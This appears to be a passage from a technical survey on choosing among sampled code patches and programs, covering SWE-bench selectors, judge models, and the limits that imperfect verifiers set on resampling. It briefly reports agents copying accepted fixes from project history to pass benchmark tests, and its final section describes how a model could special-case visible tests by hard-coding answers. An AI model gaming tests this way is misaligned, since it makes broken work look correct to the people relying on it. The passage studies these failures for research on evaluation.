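Most research on this problem uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues (problem reports) from GitHub. The agent receives an issue and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. A patch counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the others already pass and should keep passing.

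Projects have plenty of tests, but most don't check for the new bug. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 16,550 fixes from GitHub. The average fix had 42 tests that already passed without it and only two that it made pass. Developers usually add tests for a bug along with the fix, so a selector working on an open issue has only the older tests. These can show that a patch has not broken existing behaviour, but a patch that changed nothing would pass them too.

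Brown and colleagues ran an early sampling experiment on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one patch each. With 250 patches per task, at least one patch was correct for 56% of the tasks. The 56% is the solve rate when the benchmark's own hidden tests are used to choose the patch.

They also found that 11.3% of the tasks had inconsistent tests, which could pass a patch on one run and fail it on the next. Such tests can distort coverage much more than pass@1. If a task's tests accept a wrong patch 1% of the time, pass@1 on that task rises by at most one percentage point. But if the benchmark tests each patch once, the chance that at least one of 250 wrong patches passes is 92%.

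The selection experiments below all use SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Human annotators checked that these tasks have clear descriptions and tests that accept correct fixes.

### Regression tests, reproduction tests and a judge

A typical selector has three stages:

1. It runs the project's existing tests as *regression tests* and keeps the patches with the best results.
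2. A model writes *reproduction tests*, which should fail on the original code and pass once a patch has fixed the bug. The selector counts how many each patch passes.
3. A scoring model or judge reads the leading patches and picks one.

Reproduction tests have an advantage over the tests that models write for contest problems because the original code is known to contain the bug, so a reproduction test that passes on it must be faulty. However, this check doesn't catch a test that fails on all code. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) therefore let the model revise each test together with its patch, so that it could confirm that the test failed before the patch and passed after it.

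Suppose a calendar library crashes on events that end at midnight, and an agent has written four patches. A model has written ten reproduction tests, two of them with wrong expected results:

| Patch | What it does | Regression tests | Reproduction tests passed | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrects the calculation of the end time | All pass | 8 | 0.80 |
| B | Adds a special case for the date in the issue | All pass | 8 | 0.55 |
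| C | Changes how the whole library stores times | One fails | 8 | 0.60 |
| D | Catches the error and drops the event | All pass | 3 | 0.90 |

Only A is correct. The regression tests eliminate C, but the reproduction tests cannot separate A from B because those tests all use the date in the issue. The scoring model alone would pick D, perhaps because the agent explained that patch confidently. Running the tests first and then breaking the tie with the scoring model selects A.

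### Combining tests with a scoring model

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, found both of these weaknesses in practice. Their agent, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote 26 patches per task. A second model explored the project's existing tests and wrote scripts of ten new ones. A third read the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and predicted "yes" or "no" to whether the patch was correct. Its score was

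P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The generated tests often gave correct and incorrect patches the same result. The scoring model distinguished them better, but the agent's stated reasoning could distort its scores. Accuracy levelled off at 42–43% with either method alone and reached 51.0% with both.

Ehrlich and colleagues also got their best results by combining the two. In CodeMonkeys, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten patches per task, each with its own test script. The system ran all ten scripts on all ten patches and kept the three that passed the most scripts. The model then wrote new tests to tell these three apart, much as S\* does for contest programs, and chose one after seeing the results.

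They compared this with simpler versions. Picking the patch that passed the most tests worked better than having the model choose directly from all ten patches. Having the model choose from only the top three worked better still, and writing new tests improved the result further.

| System | Patches | One patch | Selected | Perfect selection | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, tests or scoring model alone | 26 | 34.4% | 42–43% | 64.4% | 25–29% |
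| R2E-Gym, both | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| CodeMonkeys | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| CodeMonkeys selector, patches from five systems | 5 | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 27% |

For the last row, Ehrlich and colleagues pooled the final patches from CodeMonkeys and the four leading systems of January 2025. The selector beat the best of the five systems by only 3.4 points. It may have recovered less of the gap because each patch was already one system's final choice, or because they did not filter the patches by tests in this experiment.

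The main CodeMonkeys run cost about $2,292 for all 500 tasks, or $4.58 per task. The final selection accounted for only 5.8% of the total, but it reused test scripts that had cost another 19%.

### Judging patches without running them

Running a patch requires a working copy of the project with the right version of every library it depends on, which can be hard to set up. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared one selector that runs code with four that do not:

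- **Text similarity** picks the patch whose text is most like the other patches.
- **Direct judging** has GPT-5 read the issue and each patch and estimate whether the patch is correct.
- **Generated tests** come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which explores the project before writing them. This is the only one of the five that runs the patches.
- **Reference patch** has Sonnet 4.5 write its own fix. GPT-5 then scores how similar each candidate is to it.
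- **Rubric** has Sonnet 4.5 explore the project and write a checklist. GPT-5 marks each patch against it.

A rubric item might require the patch to add a particular method to a particular class. Each item i has a weight w from 1 to 3 and a mark s of 0 or 1, and the patch's score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

All five selectors chose from the same 16 patches per task. Choosing at random would have solved 22.6% of the tasks with Qwen3-32B's patches and 39.6% with Qwen3-Coder-30B's. Perfect selection would have solved 51.4% and 65.6%, respectively.

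| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Recovered share | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Reference patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Direct judging | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |

The rubric came first with both models, by 3.5 and 4.0 points. It cost about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for generated tests and $0.74 for a reference patch, the other two methods that explore the project.

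Running code can still help, despite the low score for generated tests. The selector that used those tests had no scoring model to break ties, and Raghavendra and colleagues got better results by combining the tests with the rubric than by using either alone.

The rubrics' success depended heavily on having them written by a stronger model than the one that wrote the patches. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches, with GPT-5 still marking them, accuracy was only about 45% and the recovered share was about 21%. A user who can pay for Sonnet 4.5 to write a rubric could also ask it to fix the bug.

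Reading a patch can reveal problems that the hidden tests miss. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving certain figures because one part of the library passed on an empty value where another needed a drawing object. Qwen3-32B's patch avoided the crash by returning a box of zero size. The patch passed every hidden test but did not fix the underlying cause, and it scored low on the rubric.

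To check how often such objections were sound, Raghavendra and colleagues took a subset of 100 tasks and had GPT-5 review patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 considered 54% of the failed rubric items useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for instance because they required one particular fix. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, so failing a rubric item is weak evidence that a patch is wrong.

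### Scoring models and larger pools

Smaller scoring models recovered much less of the gap. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, trained agents of three sizes and generated 32 patches per task with each. They then tried four open-weight scoring models, which read the trajectories but did not run any tests. The table shows the best result for each agent:

| Agent | One patch | Selected | Perfect selection | Recovered share |
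|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Hero-7B | 50.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 30% |
| SWE-Hero-14B | 57.4% | 62.6% | 78.4% | 25% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% |

These figures slightly overstate how well selection works because they use whichever of four scoring models turned out best for each agent, and no single model was best for all three. With the largest agent, selection still fell 15.2 points short of the ceiling. Ludwig and colleagues found that the gap kept widening as they added patches, because coverage grew faster than the scoring models' accuracy.

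The recovered share was also lower for the stronger agents, as it often was on contest problems. All three shares are close to the 25–29% that R2E-Gym recovered with either tests or a scoring model alone, and well below the 55% it recovered with both.

### Predicting the test results

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict a patch's test results. The model reads the patch, reasons about what the code would do, writes out the predicted test report, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. The selector collects three verdicts on each patch and returns the patch with the best average.

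With eight patches per task, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two older scoring models, including the one from R2E-Gym, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. But the new model's input also includes the developers' accepted fix and the hidden tests. It can compare each patch with a known answer, which would be impossible for a bug nobody has fixed. The 68.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well predicted tests would work on a new issue, and the comparison with the older models unfairly favors the new one.

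Even with this help, the 32-billion-parameter version judged only 75.4% of patches correctly in a separate test. In a smaller training experiment, reasoning before giving a verdict raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

Another of their experiments better shows how much real execution helps. The agent model MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the tasks when it could run code while it worked. It solved 60.2% when a 72-billion-parameter model predicted the output of each command instead, even though the predictor could also see the accepted fix. When Ludwig and colleagues prevented agents from running code at all, the newer MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from 80.2% to 69.5%. Running code while writing a patch therefore added about 8 to 11 percentage points, as much as many selectors add afterwards.

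### When checking costs more than writing

R2E-Gym and DeepSWE-Preview score every trajectory with a model and keep the highest-scoring half. They then use regression tests and generated tests to remove more patches, and choose the remaining patch with the highest original score.

Han and colleagues counted the tokens used in this process for DeepSWE-Preview with 16 patches per task. Checking the patches took about 1,035,000 tokens per task, more than the 850,000 used to write them. The scoring model used about 827,000 of the checking tokens because it had to reread every trajectory.

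Their system, LatentSift, replaces the first reading with information that the agent's model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, known as a hidden state. LatentSift averages the hidden states within each step of a trajectory and compares the result with stored examples from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed trajectories on other projects. For step t, it calculates

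m(t) = distance to the nearest failed example − distance to the nearest successful example

A positive value means that the step looks more like one from a successful attempt. The trajectory's score is a weighted average in which later steps count more:

q = Σ t·m(t) / Σ t

LatentSift calculates this score separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output it received. It ranks the patches on each score, takes each patch's worst rank, and averages that with the patch's rank from a small trained scorer. It keeps the top half. The tests remove more patches, and the full scoring model reads only the four or so that remain.

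This reduced the number of tokens used for checking by 62%, to about 392,000 per task. Accuracy rose slightly, from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of only about four tasks. For two other agents, token use for checking fell by about half, with accuracy equal or slightly higher. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, so a user could not apply it to a model available only through a company's servers.

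A far simpler filter could provide much of the saving, because it is easy to keep a correct patch when discarding half the patches. On tasks with at least one correct patch among the 16, a random half still contained one 93.2% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the scoring model and 97.7% for LatentSift. Keeping the trajectories with the fewest steps led to a final accuracy of 58.4%.

These percentages are consistent with about 351 tasks, or 70% of the benchmark, having at least one correct patch. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, DeepSWE-Preview solves 42.2% with one patch. If the 70% estimate is right, the full process recovered roughly 60% of the gap between those two rates with or without LatentSift, similar to R2E-Gym's 55%.

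### How much room SWE-bench Verified leaves

Better models have closed much of the gap these selectors targeted. In January 2025, choosing perfectly among the patches of five leading systems would have solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 80.2% with one patch per issue, so a selector could add at most 19.8 points. Some of those points may be out of reach even with good patches, for reasons such as faulty tests.

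Agents can also pass the benchmark's hidden tests by copying the accepted fix, which a project's history sometimes contains. Agents have looked up fixes this way, and doing so raises both pass@1 and coverage. Ludwig and colleagues deleted the later history before running their agents, and Sun and colleagues blocked the commands that display it. Other researchers have published many scores without stating whether the agent could see that history.

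The 12 projects are all popular Python software that is probably well covered in models' training data. Ehrlich and colleagues expect that their method of finding the relevant files would need changes for private or unfamiliar projects. Selecting a patch may also be harder for those projects, since it too requires understanding the project.

Other benchmarks leave more room for selection to improve results. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in several programming languages, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 74.1% with one patch and SWE-Hero-32B solved 44.1%. But Ludwig and colleagues tested their scoring models only on SWE-bench Verified, and Han and colleagues leave other languages and benchmarks to future work.

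## Where selection stops improving, and why

If a test suite accepts even a few wrong programs, it limits what selection can achieve, and drawing more samples does not raise that limit. The limit is high on tasks the model usually gets right and low on tasks it rarely gets right.

### The ceiling

Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct programs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A candidate is then both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

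pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. A larger pool only makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before testing, the odds that a program is correct are p to 1 − p, and passing the tests multiplies them by t/f. Tests with t = 1 and f = 0.01 multiply the odds by 100:

| p | Odds before testing | Odds after passing | Accepted programs that are correct |
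|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | 100 to 999 | 9% |

Rejecting correct programs also lowers the ceiling, and halving t lowers it as much as doubling f. The exception is a verifier that never accepts a wrong program, such as a sound proof checker. Its ceiling is 100% for any t above zero, and false rejections only increase the number of samples needed.

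Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success for a selector that picks at random among the accepted programs. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate, the chance of returning a correct program from N samples is

(pt / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. For a task with p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.01, it gives:

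| Samples | Perfect selection | Random accepted program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

With ten samples, these tests are almost as good as a perfect selector, so a small trial would barely reveal the problem. AlphaCode's curve for filtering alone flattened for the same reason, although allowing ten submissions per problem raised the level it reached.

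### Why later answers are less reliable

Many systems sample only until a program passes the tests. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where the highest achievable success rate is lower.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, illustrate this with a model that has only two levels of difficulty. They took its settings from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In 58% of tasks, the model writes a correct program 87% of the time, and in the other 42% it does so 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the ceiling is 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. Working through the attempts one at a time gives:

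| Attempt | Tasks still unanswered | Newly accepted programs that are correct | Tasks solved so far | Tasks answered wrongly so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 64% | 17% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% | 67% | 21% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% | 69% | 24% |

By the fourth attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, so most of the new answers are wrong even though the model is no worse than it was on the first attempt.

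Whether to keep sampling depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and no answer scores 0, another attempt is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of the programs it newly accepts are correct. With c = 0, more attempts never lower the expected score. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and in this example the system should stop after two attempts. With c = 4, the threshold is 80%, and it should stop after one. With c = 10, the threshold is 91%, and it should make no attempts.

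### The measurements on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl and colleagues gave the first full account of this ceiling for code. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs for correctness with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o. No amount of sampling with those tests could bring such a model up to GPT-4o's level, even if the samples were free.

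Stroebl and colleagues also measured how the best number of attempts depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. When that penalty was four times the reward for a correct answer, five attempts or fewer were best for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With smaller penalties, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their share of wrong answers rose more slowly with more attempts.

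The experiment has several limits:

- The selector returned the first program that passed. It did not compare accepted programs with each other.
- People wrote the tests, which almost never rejected a correct program. Generated tests make both kinds of mistake.
- Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.
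- Some of the "wrong" programs are debatable. One raised an error when given an empty list, where the extended tests wanted an empty list back.
- The costs are assumptions. Nobody measured what a wrong program costs in a real deployment.

The benchmarks were also short Python exercises, and the strongest model tested was GPT-4o. The argument for a ceiling still applies to newer models, but five attempts may not be the optimum for them.

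Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that f, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests, rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This does not contradict the original finding, because the comparison with GPT-4o depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the weak model is correct 10% of the time and the strong one 87%, these values of f mean that about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and harder for tests to catch, but they are rare enough that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

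A developer who measures f with one model therefore can't assume f will be the same for the next one. Tests that caught nearly all of an old model's mistakes may miss a third of a new model's.

### Two ways past the simple formula

The formula assumes a single value of f, but f varies from task to task. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs on the example tests and found that f was zero for most tasks and high for a few. This variation can greatly raise the average ceiling. Suppose p is 1% on each of 20 tasks and f averages 1%. If f is 1% on every task, the ceiling is 50%. If f is 20% on one task and zero on the other 19, the average ceiling is 95%, because it is about 5% on that task and 100% on the rest.

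An average f can therefore make a test suite look much worse than it is. It can also hide that f varies with difficulty. One scoring model for software patches was more lenient on easy issues, and allowing for this reduced the error in Iyengar's forecasts from 5.4 points to 2.7.

The formula also treats all accepted programs alike, but a selector that compares them can do better. With p = 0.01, f = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, the verifier accepts about 100 correct programs and 99 wrong ones. If the wrong ones have many different bugs, the correct programs form by far the largest cluster with the same behaviour, and choosing from it is almost always right, but if all 99 share one bug, the choice is right only about half the time. With such a selector, the ceiling depends on how common the most frequent mistake is among the accepted programs, rather than on the total number of wrong ones.

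### Stricter verifiers

Some verifiers score each program, so a developer can set a minimum score for acceptance. Raising this threshold lets through fewer wrong programs but also fewer correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t, the fraction of correct programs accepted, against f, the fraction of wrong programs accepted, for every threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed how the curve's shape determines what extra sampling can achieve.

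A stricter threshold costs more samples, because the system has to draw 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) candidates on average before it accepts one. As the threshold rises, both t and f shrink towards zero, and what matters is the ratio between them. If m is the slope of the curve where it leaves zero, accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1, a slope of 10 limits accuracy to 53%, and a slope of 100 limits it to 92%. If some threshold accepts a few correct programs and no wrong ones, accuracy reaches 100% and the expected number of samples is finite. A pass-or-fail test suite has only one threshold, so the slope is that of the line from zero to its single point, t/f, which gives the same ceiling as before.

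At small budgets, the opposite end of the curve matters, because a system that can draw only one or two samples per answer has to use a loose threshold. It benefits from a verifier that filters out the very worst programs. Picking the best of a large pool requires a verifier that can separate excellent programs from those that only look excellent. The same verifier may do one of these tasks well and the other badly.

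Dorner and colleagues prove that, for this reason, results at a small budget generally cannot predict results at a large one. Even with a well-behaved curve, the same early results can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfection. Returning the highest-scoring of N samples approaches the same limit as sampling until a score passes the threshold, but it needs more samples. Their experiments, which used Qwen and Llama models to verify mathematics answers, agreed with the theory.

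The gain from resampling is easier to predict when the verifier gives a fixed yes or no. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) estimated this gain for 144 pairs of models by running the verifier once on a set of answers, then compared the estimates with the actual gains. The two agreed better when the system could make up to ten attempts than when it was limited to three. This fits the theory, since one round is enough to estimate t and f for a fixed verifier, but not for untested thresholds.

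### Dividing a budget between writing and checking

Iyengar used the success formula to plan how to allocate a fixed budget. The method, SPLIT, first takes a few dozen samples per task on a small set of tasks with known answers. From these samples, it estimates how hard the tasks are, how often the verifier errs and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then chooses the models, number of samples and amount of checking for new tasks.

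On held-out tasks, the best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on mathematics problems, mainly because the smallest budgets were too small for one of its samples.

On SWE-bench Verified, using a verifier (a model that scores patches) to accept or reject a single patch lowered the solve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and there was no other patch to return. The best plan used no verifier when there was only one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

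Adding judge calls helps only if it raises t/f, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of one increased the acceptance of correct answers by 2.6% and of wrong answers by 5.2%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judge models, so repeated calls mostly repeated the mistake. On the science questions in GPQA, the majority verdict accepted more correct answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones, which added 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

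The ceiling was less visible with real tests on code than in simulations. On CodeContests, success under SPLIT's plans rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the budget grew from 4 to 256 units per task, counting one sample from an 8-billion-parameter model as one unit. Success had not leveled off at 256 units because the example tests rarely accepted a wrong program and most of the unsolved tasks had no correct candidate. For those models and budgets, the main obstacle was still generating a correct program.

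Wrong acceptances also limit the benefit of moving attempts between tasks. An extra attempt helps most on a task of medium difficulty, since an easy task is probably solved already and another attempt at a hopeless one will probably fail. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used a related model's past results to decide which tasks got more attempts. With a perfect verifier and an average of 16 attempts per task, this raised the share of tasks solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. On hard tasks, 5% is too high because f has to be well below p.

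### Voting and reward models on mathematics

Brown and colleagues found a much earlier plateau on mathematics, where they could not select answers by running tests. They drew up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then tried selecting an answer by majority vote, by highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores.

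| Answers per problem | Selector that improved most | Perfect selection | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.50% | 82.9% | about 24% |
| 10,000 | 41.41% | 98.44% | about 20% |

The recovered shares are based on a single-try accuracy of 27%, which Iyengar calculated from the same samples. Sampling a hundred times as many answers raised the ceiling by 15.5 points but raised the accuracy of each of the three selectors by less than one point. Iyengar found that a plain majority vote over the same samples stayed near 43%.

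Voting levels off once the most common answer is clear, as it does with programs. A larger pool contains answers with higher scores, but choosing the highest-scoring answer stops improving accuracy when those answers are no more likely to be correct. The scoring models for software patches fell behind coverage in a similar way.

A better verifier could probably have picked the correct answer more often from the same samples. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the correct answer on a set of easier word problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Even on problems the model rarely solved, most correct answers came from sound reasoning that a verifier could recognise.

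### Tests that share the program's mistake

Generated tests work poorly when the model writing them misunderstands the task in the same way as the model writing the programs. In *Verification Trap*, a separate project from DiffCodeGen, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such a misunderstanding by adding one misleading sentence to each task description and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, they wrote that the input was already sorted, and for LiveCodeBench, that every input was small.

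Each model wrote 64 programs per task, and the selector returned the one that passed the largest share of the generated tests. The first three columns of figures are for the original descriptions. The last two compare the recovered shares without and with the misleading sentence.

| Task set and model | pass@1 | Selected accuracy | pass@64 | Recovered share, original | Recovered share, misleading |
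|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.0% | 82.1% | 94.5% | 25% | 34% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 84.8% | 85.2% | 93.3% | 5% | 40% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 31% | 18% |
| HumanEval+, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 64.5% | 72.9% | 94.3% | 28% | 25% |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o mini | 83.2% | 86.7% | 95.3% | 28% | 18% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% | 39% | 27% |
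| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 77.2% | 83.9% | 44% | 50% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 70.6% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 50% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.1% | 75.7% | 88.5% | 65% | 62% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.3% | 80.5% | 90.6% | 59% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 74.5% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 71% | 63% |

With the original descriptions, generated tests recovered between 5% and 71% of the gap. The HumanEval+ figures are noisy because the gaps are small. For the 14B model, a single task changes the share recovered by about eight percentage points. The shares on LiveCodeBench are far above the 23% that Hu measured for generated tests. One likely reason is that this selector ranks programs by the fraction of tests they pass, while Hu's required a program to pass them all.

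The misleading sentence lowered the selected accuracy in all 11 cases, by 8.4 points overall. About half of that loss came from pools that no longer contained a correct program, and the other half from pools where the selector chose a wrong program even though a correct one was available. The recovered share fell in seven cases, rose in three and barely changed in one. It is a poor measure of the harm to selection because the sentence also made the programs themselves so much worse.

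The tests did reflect the mistake, though. On HumanEval+, the share of unsorted lists in the 32B model's tests fell from 40.6% with the original description to 21.8% with the misleading one. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead made little difference. When He and colleagues kept the same pool of programs and removed the misleading sentence only from the test writer's prompt, the share of tasks on which the selector missed a correct program fell by 3 to 8 percentage points.

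More tests from the same source did not help much. Going from 5 tests to 30 left the number of missed programs unchanged for the 7B model on HumanEval+ and reduced it by 2.6 points on MBPP. The extra tests mostly contained the same kind of input.

Evidence from elsewhere helped more. These are the results of different remedies for the 7B model on HumanEval+:

| Remedy | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|
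| None | 77.0% |
| More generated tests | 78.0% |
| More candidates | 76.7% |
| New candidates, same selector | 77.7% |
| New candidates, preferred when scores are close | 81.1% |
| New candidates and a model that reviews the code | 81.8% |
| New candidates and several such reviews | 82.4% |

The best result was eight more tasks solved out of 148. Preferring the new candidates was enough to produce most of that gain, so not all of it can be credited to independent evidence. The model wrote those candidates from the original description, with an instruction not to assume that inputs are sorted. A user who had written the misleading sentence by mistake would have no original description to supply. But the reviews still helped when the reviewer saw the misleading version. In a separate comparison, the selected accuracy was 80.4% with that version and 81.1% with the original.

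The experiment also counts a program as wrong if it relies on a false statement about the data in its instructions. It therefore represents a user who is mistaken about their own data better than it represents an ordinary task. It was not designed to measure how often users make such mistakes.

### Programs that fit only the visible tests

Filtering removes wrong programs that fail the visible tests but keeps wrong programs that pass them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates are correct, 20 work only on inputs like those in the tests, and the rest fail the tests. Those 20 make up 0.2% of all candidates but two thirds of the ones that pass. Sampling until a program passes, or repairing one until it does, gives such programs more chances to appear.

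Most of the documented cases look accidental. In one of Stroebl and colleagues' examples, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests contained only whole numbers, so this didn't affect the results. In another, the task was to subtract the first odd number in a list from the first even one, and the program dropped the minus sign from negative answers. Both programs attempt the task but contain an ordinary bug that did not show up in the tests.

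A model that can see the tests could also special-case them deliberately. If one test requires [1, 2, 2, 3] to give 1, the model could write a program that checks for exactly that list and returns 1. With enough such checks, a program can pass any number of visible tests without implementing a general solution.

The measured rates of wrong programs that pass do not distinguish programs that pass by accident from those that special-case the tests. Iyengar's range of 1.5% to 31% covers every program that passed the original HumanEval tests and failed the extended ones, whatever the reason. The 11% that Xie and colleagues found among programs that had passed the example tests on new Codeforces problems also includes both kinds. Telling them apart requires reading the code. Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen false positives and described logic errors, mishandled edge cases and slow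 algorithms, but no stored answers. Ten is a small sample, and if a quarter of all false positives were special-cased, it would include none about 6% of the time. The models were also older, wrote short functions and could not revise a program after it failed a test.

More varied tests catch accidental bugs even if the model can see the tests, but they help against special-casing only if the model cannot see them while writing the program. Otherwise, it could hard-code those answers too.
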